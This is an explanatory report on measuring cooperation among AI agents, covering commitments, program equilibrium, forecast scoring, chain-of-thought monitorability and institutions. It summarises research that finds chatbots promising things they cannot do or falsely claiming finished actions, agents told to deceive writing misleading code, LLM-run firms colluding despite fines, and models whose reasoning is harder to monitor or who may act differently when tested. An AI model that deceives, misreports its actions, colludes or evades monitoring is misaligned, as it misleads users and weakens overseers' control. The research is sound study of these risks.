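Mistaken fines weaken deterrence. If the enforcer wrongly fines honest players 10% of the time, honest players also expect to pay fines, so deterrence depends on how far the detection rate exceeds the rate of mistaken fines. The fine of 2 then deters cheating only if the detection rate is above 35%. A player also cannot lose more than it owns, so no detection rate is high enough to deter a player that owns only 0.4.

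A deposit solves the problem of collecting the fine. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, includes a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both breach. A player who breaches alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both players first post a deposit of 2, and a lone breacher's deposit goes to the other player. Breaching alone then yields 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so a player no longer gains by breaching against a cooperator but doesn't lose by it either. The deposit also means that a player who cooperates with a breacher gets 2, which is better than the 1 from mutual breach, so fear that the other player will breach is no longer a reason to do the same.

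Losing future business can also serve as a penalty. Suppose one breach in the Prisoner's Dilemma means the partner never cooperates again. The breacher gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), and the expected loss exceeds the gain when *d* is above one third. In the last round the penalty is zero, which is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to withhold the final payment.

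### Contracts that a program enforces

A program can carry out an agreement automatically, so the parties don't have to trust each other to perform it. In earlier experiments, agents trained by reinforcement learning bargained over a single number in a fixed contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write their own terms instead.

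Their test is a board game for two players, Red and Blue, who cross a four-by-four grid of coloured squares. Entering a square requires a chip of its colour, and each player starts with 16 chips, none in the other's colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and failing earns nothing. Players can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep their promises, and the researchers record how often players fail to keep them.

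They compare this with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiate before moving:

- **Coded trades.** A program transfers chips for the squares that the contract lists. A player who cannot pay scores zero.
- **Trades in plain language.** Another model reads the negotiation and decides whether each move falls under the agreement.
- **Coded points.** A player promises up to 20 points to the other if a named player reaches the goal, and a program moves the points at the end.

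The third kind shows how a binding promise can support a non-binding one. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in the minimum six moves and Blue needs one red chip. Without cooperation, Red gets 70 and Blue gets 0. If Blue signs a contract to give Red 10 points when Blue reaches the goal, Red gains 10 by giving Blue a chip worth 5, so Red has a reason to keep its own unenforced promise to help. Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, for a total of 140, the most the pair can get.

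Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards. The models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help, and contracts could raise joint results above what ordinary trading achieved. Each model played against a copy of itself, so the results do not cover contracts between different models.

### When an AI system makes the promise

An AI system's willingness to keep a promise matters only if it is able to keep it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They sent four small open models 293 requests that could prompt such promises. When the models had no tools, in 45.9% of replies they either promised something they could not do or claimed to have done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of its replies, although it also judged the replies.

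The checker sometimes flagged harmless replies, but after a cautious correction for this, the rate for the small models is still at least 31.5%. Telling these models when they would and would not run reduced the rate to 25.0%. When a scheduling tool was available, the same information made no difference, and some models still promised reminders without setting them. Before deployment, an assessor can find promises that a system cannot keep by comparing its promises with its tools. The assessor should report these separately from promises that the system could have kept.

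Even a feasible promise may not bind a system that its operator can copy, retrain or restart. A restarted agent may have no record of the promise. A retrained one may remember it but act differently, so the assessor has to measure again, after each update, how often the agent keeps its promises. Punishing one copy may not deter the others, as in the earlier example of the twins who are content as long as either gets what she wants.

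Wyse and colleagues point out that agents which people can start and stop at will may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where an agent loses all future cooperation after a breach if its record follows it, a 6% chance that the record will follow is enough to deter an agent that expects nine more rounds. The chance must be above 50% if the agent expects only one more round. Both figures assume that the agent cares about its later payoffs, which a copy about to shut down may not.

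For now, the firmest basis for an AI system's promise is usually the person or company behind it (its principal), who has assets and can be found. The promise is then the principal's, and the assessor should test whether the agent stays within what its principal has agreed to. Because an AI system can be copied, an assessor can put the same system through the same temptation a thousand times, which is impossible with a person.

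### When a person or company makes the promise

Suppose a developer promises an AI system that if the system reveals a hidden flaw in its own behaviour, the developer will preserve a copy of it and spend a certain sum on a cause the system chooses. Once the system reveals the flaw, the developer has what it wanted and could save money by breaking the promise. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party acts first and depends on the other to deliver later.

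An AI system is poorly placed to check whether a developer will keep a promise. The developer controls what the system sees and remembers, and may have made similar promises in tests without meaning them. A system that has learned about such tests from its training data has good reason to doubt a genuine offer. Assessors who make false promises to measure how much promises influence a system can therefore destroy the credibility they want to measure. It is better to test with small promises and keep them.

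The assessor can measure the same three quantities for a developer's promises to AI systems: how often the developer has kept costly promises, whether the system behaves differently when it receives one, and what the developer would lose by breaking it. If keeping a promise costs $1 million and a breach has a 10% chance of becoming public, the publicity would have to cost the developer more than $10 million to deter the breach. Handing the money to an independent trustee in advance is more reliable, because the developer can then no longer save the money by breaking the promise.

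AI systems cannot sue in court, so some people may want to make promises to them legally enforceable. A system that cannot rely on any promise has little reason to reveal its flaws or to bargain. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar danger in politics, where repression or civil war may be the only recourse if ruling elites cannot make credible promises or trust those of their challengers. Legal standing could also make AI systems' own promises more credible, since a system that owned assets could lose them for breaking its word.

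There are serious objections. A court would have to decide which of an AI system's thousand copies holds the claim, and whether a retrained model is still the party that made the deal. AI systems that own property would gain power that people might find hard to take back. A persuasive system could talk users into promises they later regret, and a company could move its liabilities to an AI system that owns almost nothing.

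An ordinary contract between the developer and a human trustee avoids most of these problems, because the trustee can go to court and the AI system needs no legal standing. Such a contract seems the better first step for promises of limited size. The system would still need a way to confirm that the trustee and the contract are real.

### Threats and promises that cost nothing

A device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. In Chicken, if both drivers simultaneously commit to going straight, they crash and get 0 each, which is worse than the 0.75 they would average by tossing coins. Giving each member more power to commit can therefore lower the group's result.

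An assessor should measure promises and threats separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists three relevant properties: credibility (whether an agent can make others believe it), trustworthiness (whether it keeps commitments even at a cost) and coerciveness (whether it can use threats effectively). High credibility is desirable only if the agent is also highly trustworthy, and it makes a highly coercive agent more dangerous.

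Agents can also reach a perfect keep rate by promising only what already suits them. When Shi and colleagues put Claude and GPT agents together in the Diner's Dilemma, both at first said they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so they kept every promise. Their ratings of how far they trusted each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they still earned only 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had ordered the cheap dish. Promises like these should not count towards the keep rate.

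## Measuring how well the parties can predict and inspect one another

A party can tell others what it will do by making a promise. Others can also try to predict its choices from its record, reasoning or program, and mutual transparency is how well the parties can do this for one another. To measure it, an assessor can ask each party to forecast the others' choices and compare the forecasts with what the others do. The assessor also has to state what each forecaster could see, because a partner may be easy to predict from its program but hard to predict from its last few moves.

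### Levels of access

The table lists four levels of access. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's output.

| What the observer sees | What it can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | How the party acted in earlier situations | The next situation may be new, or the stakes higher |
| Stated policy | What the party intends to do in situations that have not come up | The party may not follow its policy |
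| Written reasoning | What the party considered before a particular choice | The text may leave out what decided the choice |
| Code and weights | The whole mechanism behind the choice | The mechanism may be too complex to analyse, or the party may run a different one |

Dafoe and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify a strategy, because there are too many possible strategies and parties may have reasons to hide theirs. They also think it takes more understanding to start cooperating than to continue. Parties that have never cooperated have no experience of how the others would respond.

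Access to more information about a partner does not always help agents cooperate. In one part of CoopEval, the set of games between language models mentioned earlier, agents kept meeting new partners. They scored 0.321 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates) when they could see a partner's own recent interactions, but 0.227 when they could also see the histories of the partner's former partners and of those partners' partners. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter, but cautions that other versions of the test might give different results.

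Access also has to reveal the behaviour that matters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove this for games between programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without program access, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An assessor can test whether observers detect such differences by secretly instructing some agents to defect and checking whether observers lower their forecasts of cooperation. Trial runs can also fail to reveal how a system will behave if it can tell a test from real use.

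### Scoring a forecast

A forecast should be a probability, such as a 60% chance that the partner will cooperate. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average over many rounds of

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of cooperation, and *x* is 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and honest forecasts give the best expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 from saying so and 0.40 from claiming certainty.

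The score needs a comparison, because anyone can predict a partner that nearly always does the same thing. If a partner cooperates in 95% of rounds, an observer who always predicts cooperation is right 95% of the time without understanding the partner at all. The assessor can therefore calculate

skill = 1 − *B*/*B*₀

where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*₀ is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which here is 0.95. Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the base rate, and negative for worse ones.

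A forecaster's skill may be low because the partner behaves randomly rather than because it is opaque. If an agent cooperates at random 70% of the time, even an observer who has read its code can do no better than forecast a 70% chance of cooperation every time, which gives a skill of 0. With an AI system, the assessor can distinguish the two explanations by running the agent many times in the same situation and comparing the forecast with how often it cooperates.

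The forecasters' own instructions should stay the same at every level of access. A prompt to think about what the others might do, like the one Christoph Riedl used in experiments with groups of language models, could change the forecasts even if access stayed the same.

### Why a small improvement can matter

In the Stag Hunt, a player gets 1 for hunting the stag with a partner, −1.2 for hunting it alone and 0 for hunting hare. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner joins in with probability above about 0.55.

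Suppose the partner hunts the stag in half of all rounds. A player who knows only this base rate will always hunt hare. Now suppose the player can sort the rounds into two equal groups, one where the partner is more likely to hunt the stag and one where it is less likely. The table shows what happens as the player gets better at sorting the rounds.

| Chance of stag in the two groups | Brier score | Skill | Pair's average payoff |
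|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.248 | 0.01 | −0.30 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A skill of 0.01 changes nothing, because both forecasts are still below 0.55. At 0.04, the player starts hunting the stag in half of the rounds, and the pair's average payoff rises from −0.30 to 0.06. Much of the improvement goes to the partner, who hunts alone less often. An assessor should therefore report how often forecasts fall on the correct side of the threshold, as well as their average skill.

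### Agents that read each other's code

Transparency can change the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma even when it is played only once. Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in 2004 with program equilibrium. In this setup, each player submits a program instead of an action. The program receives the other program's source code and then chooses whether to cooperate. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this idea with language models.

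The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 1 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. However, CliqueBot is fragile, because it defects against a program that works the same way but uses different variable names.

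A program called DupocBot avoids this problem. It defects unless it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each requires a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, under which a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. DupocBot also never cooperates with a defector, because no valid proof of the defector's cooperation exists.

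Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that usually run the other program to see what it does, but in a small share of cases act without simulating anyone. These exceptions prevent two programs from simulating each other forever. If they make up 5% of cases, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

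These results assume that each player reads the exact program the other will run and can analyse it in time. They show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including mutual defection and very unequal deals.

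Duclaux and colleagues relaxed the assumption of perfect access. They studied eight simple programs and varied transparency, the fraction of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a program could remove, from 0 to 1. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable opponent. When the programs required 80% confidence and received signals about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

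The sharp threshold depends partly on what the researchers assume about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The exact figures also apply only to these eight programs.

### What language models do with each other's code

The behaviour of a language-model agent depends on billions of weights, its instructions and whatever it has just read, so nobody can prove much about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* explores an alternative in which language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. The models then rely on forecasts of each other's behaviour, which can be wrong, instead of proofs.

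Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested the accuracy of such forecasts by giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models may do better. The task covers only one very simple partner, and the figures are accuracies rather than skill scores.

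Agents running Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and each program received the opponent's current code. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost some payoff to the other two types, but not much. When the three types competed in simulation, both cooperative and deceptive populations could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

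This is limited evidence for program equilibrium. Each program played ten rounds, so cooperation could have come from ordinary reciprocity. After the first exchange, the programs also relied less on reading code and more on responding to the opponent's past moves.

### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent may try to predict another by assuming they think alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling models how similar they were to their partner in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They used nine models and stated similarities from 0 to 100%, collecting ten answers for each setting.

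When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. This drop disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the similarity score.

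The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. If it believes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b*, it expects to get

1.5 × (1 − *b*)

under the payoffs used earlier, because it gets 1.5 if the other still cooperates and 0 if both defect. Cooperating gives 1, so defecting is no better once *b* reaches one third. In the game that Kundu and colleagues used, the threshold is one half. The argument is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. A player who counts only the effects of its own action will defect even against an exact copy.

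Even if the argument is sound, it requires a similarity score that helps predict the partner's choice. Kundu and colleagues named ten sources for the score, including moral dilemmas, a personality test and two sets of random numbers. The source had little effect on how often models cooperated. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated scores based on random numbers as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%.

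Models also overestimated their similarity to others. Pairs of models often gave different answers to very hard exam questions, but a model that read another's answers and explanations usually judged the two of them to be very similar. Pairs achieved about 2% of the possible gain from cooperating when the researchers gave them the measured agreement, compared with 62% when the researchers used the models' own judgements.

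These pairs would score high on coordination capacity, but the 62% does not show that they could predict each other. An assessor can check by repeating the test with random scores. If cooperation stays the same, it comes from the label, and an opponent could exploit it by faking a high score.

### What people and AI systems can infer about each other

People and AI systems have different access to each other. A developer can rerun an AI system in the same situation, read its reasoning and examine its weights. A user usually sees only its replies and may not know when an update has changed it. An AI system may have years of someone's messages, and its training data includes a great deal of human behaviour, but it often cannot check what people tell it about its own situation.

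Experience with one kind of partner may not carry over to another. Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction.

An assessor should measure how well each party predicts the other, because an AI system may predict its users' choices well while they can hardly predict its behavior. During the test, each party should have the same access it will have in practice.

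### How far written reasoning is a reliable guide

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that must hold for this text to be useful for oversight:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read the text.
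- The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- A monitor that reads the text catches harmful behaviour.
- The monitor catches more than it would by watching actions alone.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring AI systems, but it became less reliable in some of the leading models of 2026. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Still, OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, had the monitoring been running.

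None of these three developers publishes measurements for all five conditions, and most of the published figures come from the developers' own tests. Outsiders can't easily check these figures without access to the models' full reasoning, which developers may withhold because competitors could use it to train their own models. For the same reason, agents from rival firms will often have to predict each other without seeing that reasoning.

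An assessor can use the fifth condition to measure mutual transparency. Suppose the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, observers who see only an agent's past actions score 0.20, and observers who also see its reasoning score 0.12. The observers' skill scores relative to the base-rate forecast are 0.20 and 0.52, so seeing the reasoning adds 0.32. The assessor should repeat the measurement for each new model, because the same text may help observers less if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

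### When transparency does harm

Transparency can help one party exploit another. In Chicken, a driver who can read the other's program and sees that it always swerves will go straight and get 1.5, leaving the other with 0.5. Parties that expect others to read their code may also write it to mislead. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, only the agents instructed to deceive did this regularly.

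Transparency can also support collusion. Two sellers that read each other's pricing programs could each submit a program that keeps prices high as long as the other's does, without exchanging a message or signing a contract. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model this problem, so the level of transparency at which their programs begin to cooperate is also the level at which they begin to collude. A measurement of mutual transparency should therefore state who can inspect whom, because giving the sellers access to each other's code would make collusion easier to sustain, while giving a regulator access would make it easier to detect.

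## Measuring shared rules and institutions by what they change

A group's institutions are its shared rules, norms and bodies, including the rules on who may inspect whose code. To measure how much these institutions help the group coordinate, an assessor has to decide what counts as an institution and then find out what would change without it.

### Four types of institution

| Type | Why parties follow it | Example |
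|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each gains by doing what the others do | Pulling over to the right for an ambulance |
| Norm | They believe they ought to, or fear disapproval | Taking only a fair share of the fish |
| Formal rule | Breaking it brings a stated penalty | A fine for fixing prices |
| Technical infrastructure | The system allows, blocks or records certain actions | Agent identifiers, message protocols, reputation records |

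Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write their rules in a grammar that originated with the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A full rule specifies whom it covers, what they must, may or must not do, under which conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, every firm in a market must choose its output independently, or else receive a warning when there is evidence of collusion. Without the "or else", this rule is a norm, and without the "must" as well, it is a convention, which only describes what firms usually do.

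Technical infrastructure can support the other three types. An identifier that stays the same across partners lets an agent build a reputation, and a payment system can collect fines. Infrastructure can also make a penalty unnecessary by blocking the forbidden action, as the hard commitment devices described earlier do.

### An inventory or a comparison

One way to measure institutions is to list them. This takes little effort, and the list can include laws that no assessor could suspend for a test, but it doesn't show how much each item matters or whether anyone follows it. The option to punish cheats, for instance, has little effect if nobody uses it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, SanctSim, in which reasoning models tended to opt out of punishing others at their own cost and contributed less to the group.

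The other way is to run the same group on the same tasks with an institution switched on and then off. Its effect is

coordination capacity with the institution − coordination capacity without it

with the same baseline and best achievable result in both cases. The two specialised drivers described earlier come close to such a test of a convention, since they failed far more often once their training had given them different habits.

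Comparing how a group does with and without a rule takes more work. People who have lived under a rule may keep following it after it ends, so the assessor needs separate groups for the two conditions. AI agents are easier to test because the assessor can restart them from the same state. The result applies only to the tasks in the test. It helps to record both how well the group does and how it uses the institution. In one task in *M3-BENCH*, five agents vote on a minimum contribution and a penalty, and the log includes how often they comply and punish.

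The comparison is the better measure, but the inventory is still useful for choosing which institutions to compare. It may also be the only measure available for institutions that nobody can switch off.

### CoopEval as a model

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a good template for the on-off method. Six language models played five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and they tried every combination of models wherever partners stayed fixed.

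Four of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting although all would gain from cooperating. They are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a public good, a small version of the Traveller's Dilemma, and a trust game between an investor and a business partner. The fifth is the Stag Hunt. The models played each game as it stands and with one of these mechanisms added:

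- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see the last three rounds. The rules give an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round. In one version they see a partner's own recent record, and in the other they also see the records of that partner's former partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Each player proposes a mediator, which is a public plan for choosing actions on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The players vote for one plan, and each then decides whether to delegate.
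- **Contracting.** Each player proposes payments between the players that depend on their actions. The players vote for one contract and then decide whether to accept it.

No mechanism forbids a move or adds points to the game. The scores use the earlier scale, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). In the four dilemmas, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and no outcome has a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation, so a group's average on this scale is its coordination capacity. The table gives the averages across all models, and the single-game scores are calculated from the published payoffs.

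| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public good | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
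| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the models achieved almost none of the available gains. Contracting raised the mean by 0.729 and the extended form of reputation by only 0.155, but the ranking of the mechanisms depends on the game. Repetition did best in the trust game and poorly in the public-good game, where a player must keep track of two partners. Neither form of reputation helped in the Traveller's Dilemma.

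The order is almost reversed in the Stag Hunt, which is not included in the means. Players averaged 3.67 out of 5 points with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracting, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two forms of reputation. This may be because a stag hunter only needs reassurance that the partner will also hunt stag, which a good record provides. Contracts may also have been too complicated for the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 with contracting, roughly what Qwen3-30B got with no mechanism.

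One party can also end up worse off even when the average is good. In the public-good game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely across the three repetitions.

### Why every mechanism could have worked

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers all four families of mechanism. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium through mediation or contracting. They can also do so through repetition or the extended form of reputation if another round is likely enough.

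The theorem's equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means no player would gain by changing plan at any point, even after someone has deviated. It therefore doesn't depend on threats a player would rather not carry out. For the simpler form of reputation, the researchers prove only a weaker result that allows such threats.

In each proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, the players fall back on the original equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player if only that player delegates. If the other player delegates, a player gets 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by refusing.

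A contract could instead let each player who cooperates collect 1 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −0.5 + 1, also 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual defection. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but bad equilibria remain, including one in which everyone defects and rejects every contract. The mechanisms are therefore about equally good in theory, and only the experiment shows how differently the models handle them.

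### What happens when successful models spread

Operators may replace low-earning models with higher-earning ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this over 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of all six models and increasing the shares of those that earned more than others.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
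| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. Cooperative play earned higher payoffs and spread when a mechanism was in place. These results exclude reputation because partners change every round, so there is no fixed payoff for each combination of models.

The scores after selection are for a different group, because some models have nearly disappeared from it. Much of the earlier shortfall came from particular models. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. Selection can remove a weak model only where someone is free to replace it, so results for a group with fixed members should be closer to the first column.

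### Testing one version of a mechanism

Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Mediation and contracting may owe their success to the vote, because one well-designed proposal is often enough for everybody. Reputation may have done badly because the agents saw one another's records but had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. A version with a shared norm might do much better.

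Tewolde proposes that designers publish a *mechanism card* for each mechanism, like the model cards that AI companies publish. It would list what the mechanism requires, what its designers can prove about it, which version they tested, how well it performed and which safety failures they saw. These cards would make an inventory far more informative, since each entry would come with a measured effect. An assessor would still have to check that the effect holds for the group in question. CoopEval tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the mechanisms may rank differently with newer models.

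### A fishery with self-made laws

The CoopEval researchers chose the institutions, but Rehm (2026) let agents write their own in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and leaves the game for good if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings.

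When self-government is on, agents can propose laws as short programs. A checker tests each one, the agents vote, and laws that pass run automatically in every later round. When self-government is off, the agents can still talk but cannot make laws. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models, with matched starting conditions.

When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%. If the laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correction for the study's six main comparisons. The result is therefore promising but weak. Runs in which the agents expelled a member also counted as successes, as long as nobody starved.

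Under the worst scarcity, where the lake could eventually feed only four agents, self-government raised the success rate from zero to just 2.5%. The agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. Adding a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents passed laws to share it out.

The treasury could not have helped without laws, because only a law could release the money, and the laws achieved little without the treasury. Switching off either one would therefore remove nearly the whole gain, so adding the two losses would count the same gain twice. When institutions depend on each other in this way, the assessor should test them separately and together.

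Small details of an institution can matter as much as its presence. Rehm had agents vote on several versions of a law that expels a member. The law passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effect, though an inventory would list both as the same voting procedure.

A comparison is also hard to interpret if more than the institution changes. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. But the leaders had personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents.

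Those personalities mattered. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the average harvest was 118 with no leader and 179 with elected leaders. With a single unelected leader, it was 221 if the leader cared about the group and 101 if the leader was competitive. Isolating the effect of elections would require keeping the same personalities in every condition.

### Rules that work by reducing coordination

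Some institutions exist to stop parties from coordinating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested rules against collusion in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each makes mainly one good and faces little competition. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

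- no rules against collusion
- a written ban in each firm's instructions, with no enforcement
- a public set of rules with automatic monitoring, warnings, fines and temporary suspension from the market

They graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms divided the market than independent firms would.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
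|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and for two firms running GPT-5 Mini the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An inventory of institutions would still count this ban. The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models. Firms were still fined 427 times in 90 runs, so the threat of a penalty alone did not stop them from breaking the rules.

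The test has two limitations. The monitor checks for some of the same patterns that determine the grade, so firms might have learned to avoid those patterns while colluding in another way. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice of their status every round. The test had no condition with notices but no fines, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

If an assessor counts only the firms' welfare, rules like these lower coordination capacity, as intended. Total profits fell by about 16%, partly because of the fines. An assessor should therefore state in advance whose coordination an institution is meant to help or hinder.

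### Groups that include people

All of these experiments used only AI agents. In a mixed group, some rules bind people but not AI systems. An employee who leaks a client's data may lose their job or be taken to court, but an AI agent that does the same has no job to lose and cannot be sued. The penalty may fall on the agent's principal instead, but it will affect the agent's behaviour only if the principal changes the agent's instructions or replaces the agent. Other rules bind AI systems but not people. A filter that stops an agent from sending a file does not stop a colleague from reading it out over the phone.

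For each rule, the assessor should therefore record whom it binds, who would bear the penalty, and who can detect a breach. The on-off comparison should cover dealings among people, among AI systems, and between people and AI systems, because a rule that greatly improves cooperation among people may add nothing once half the group is AI agents.

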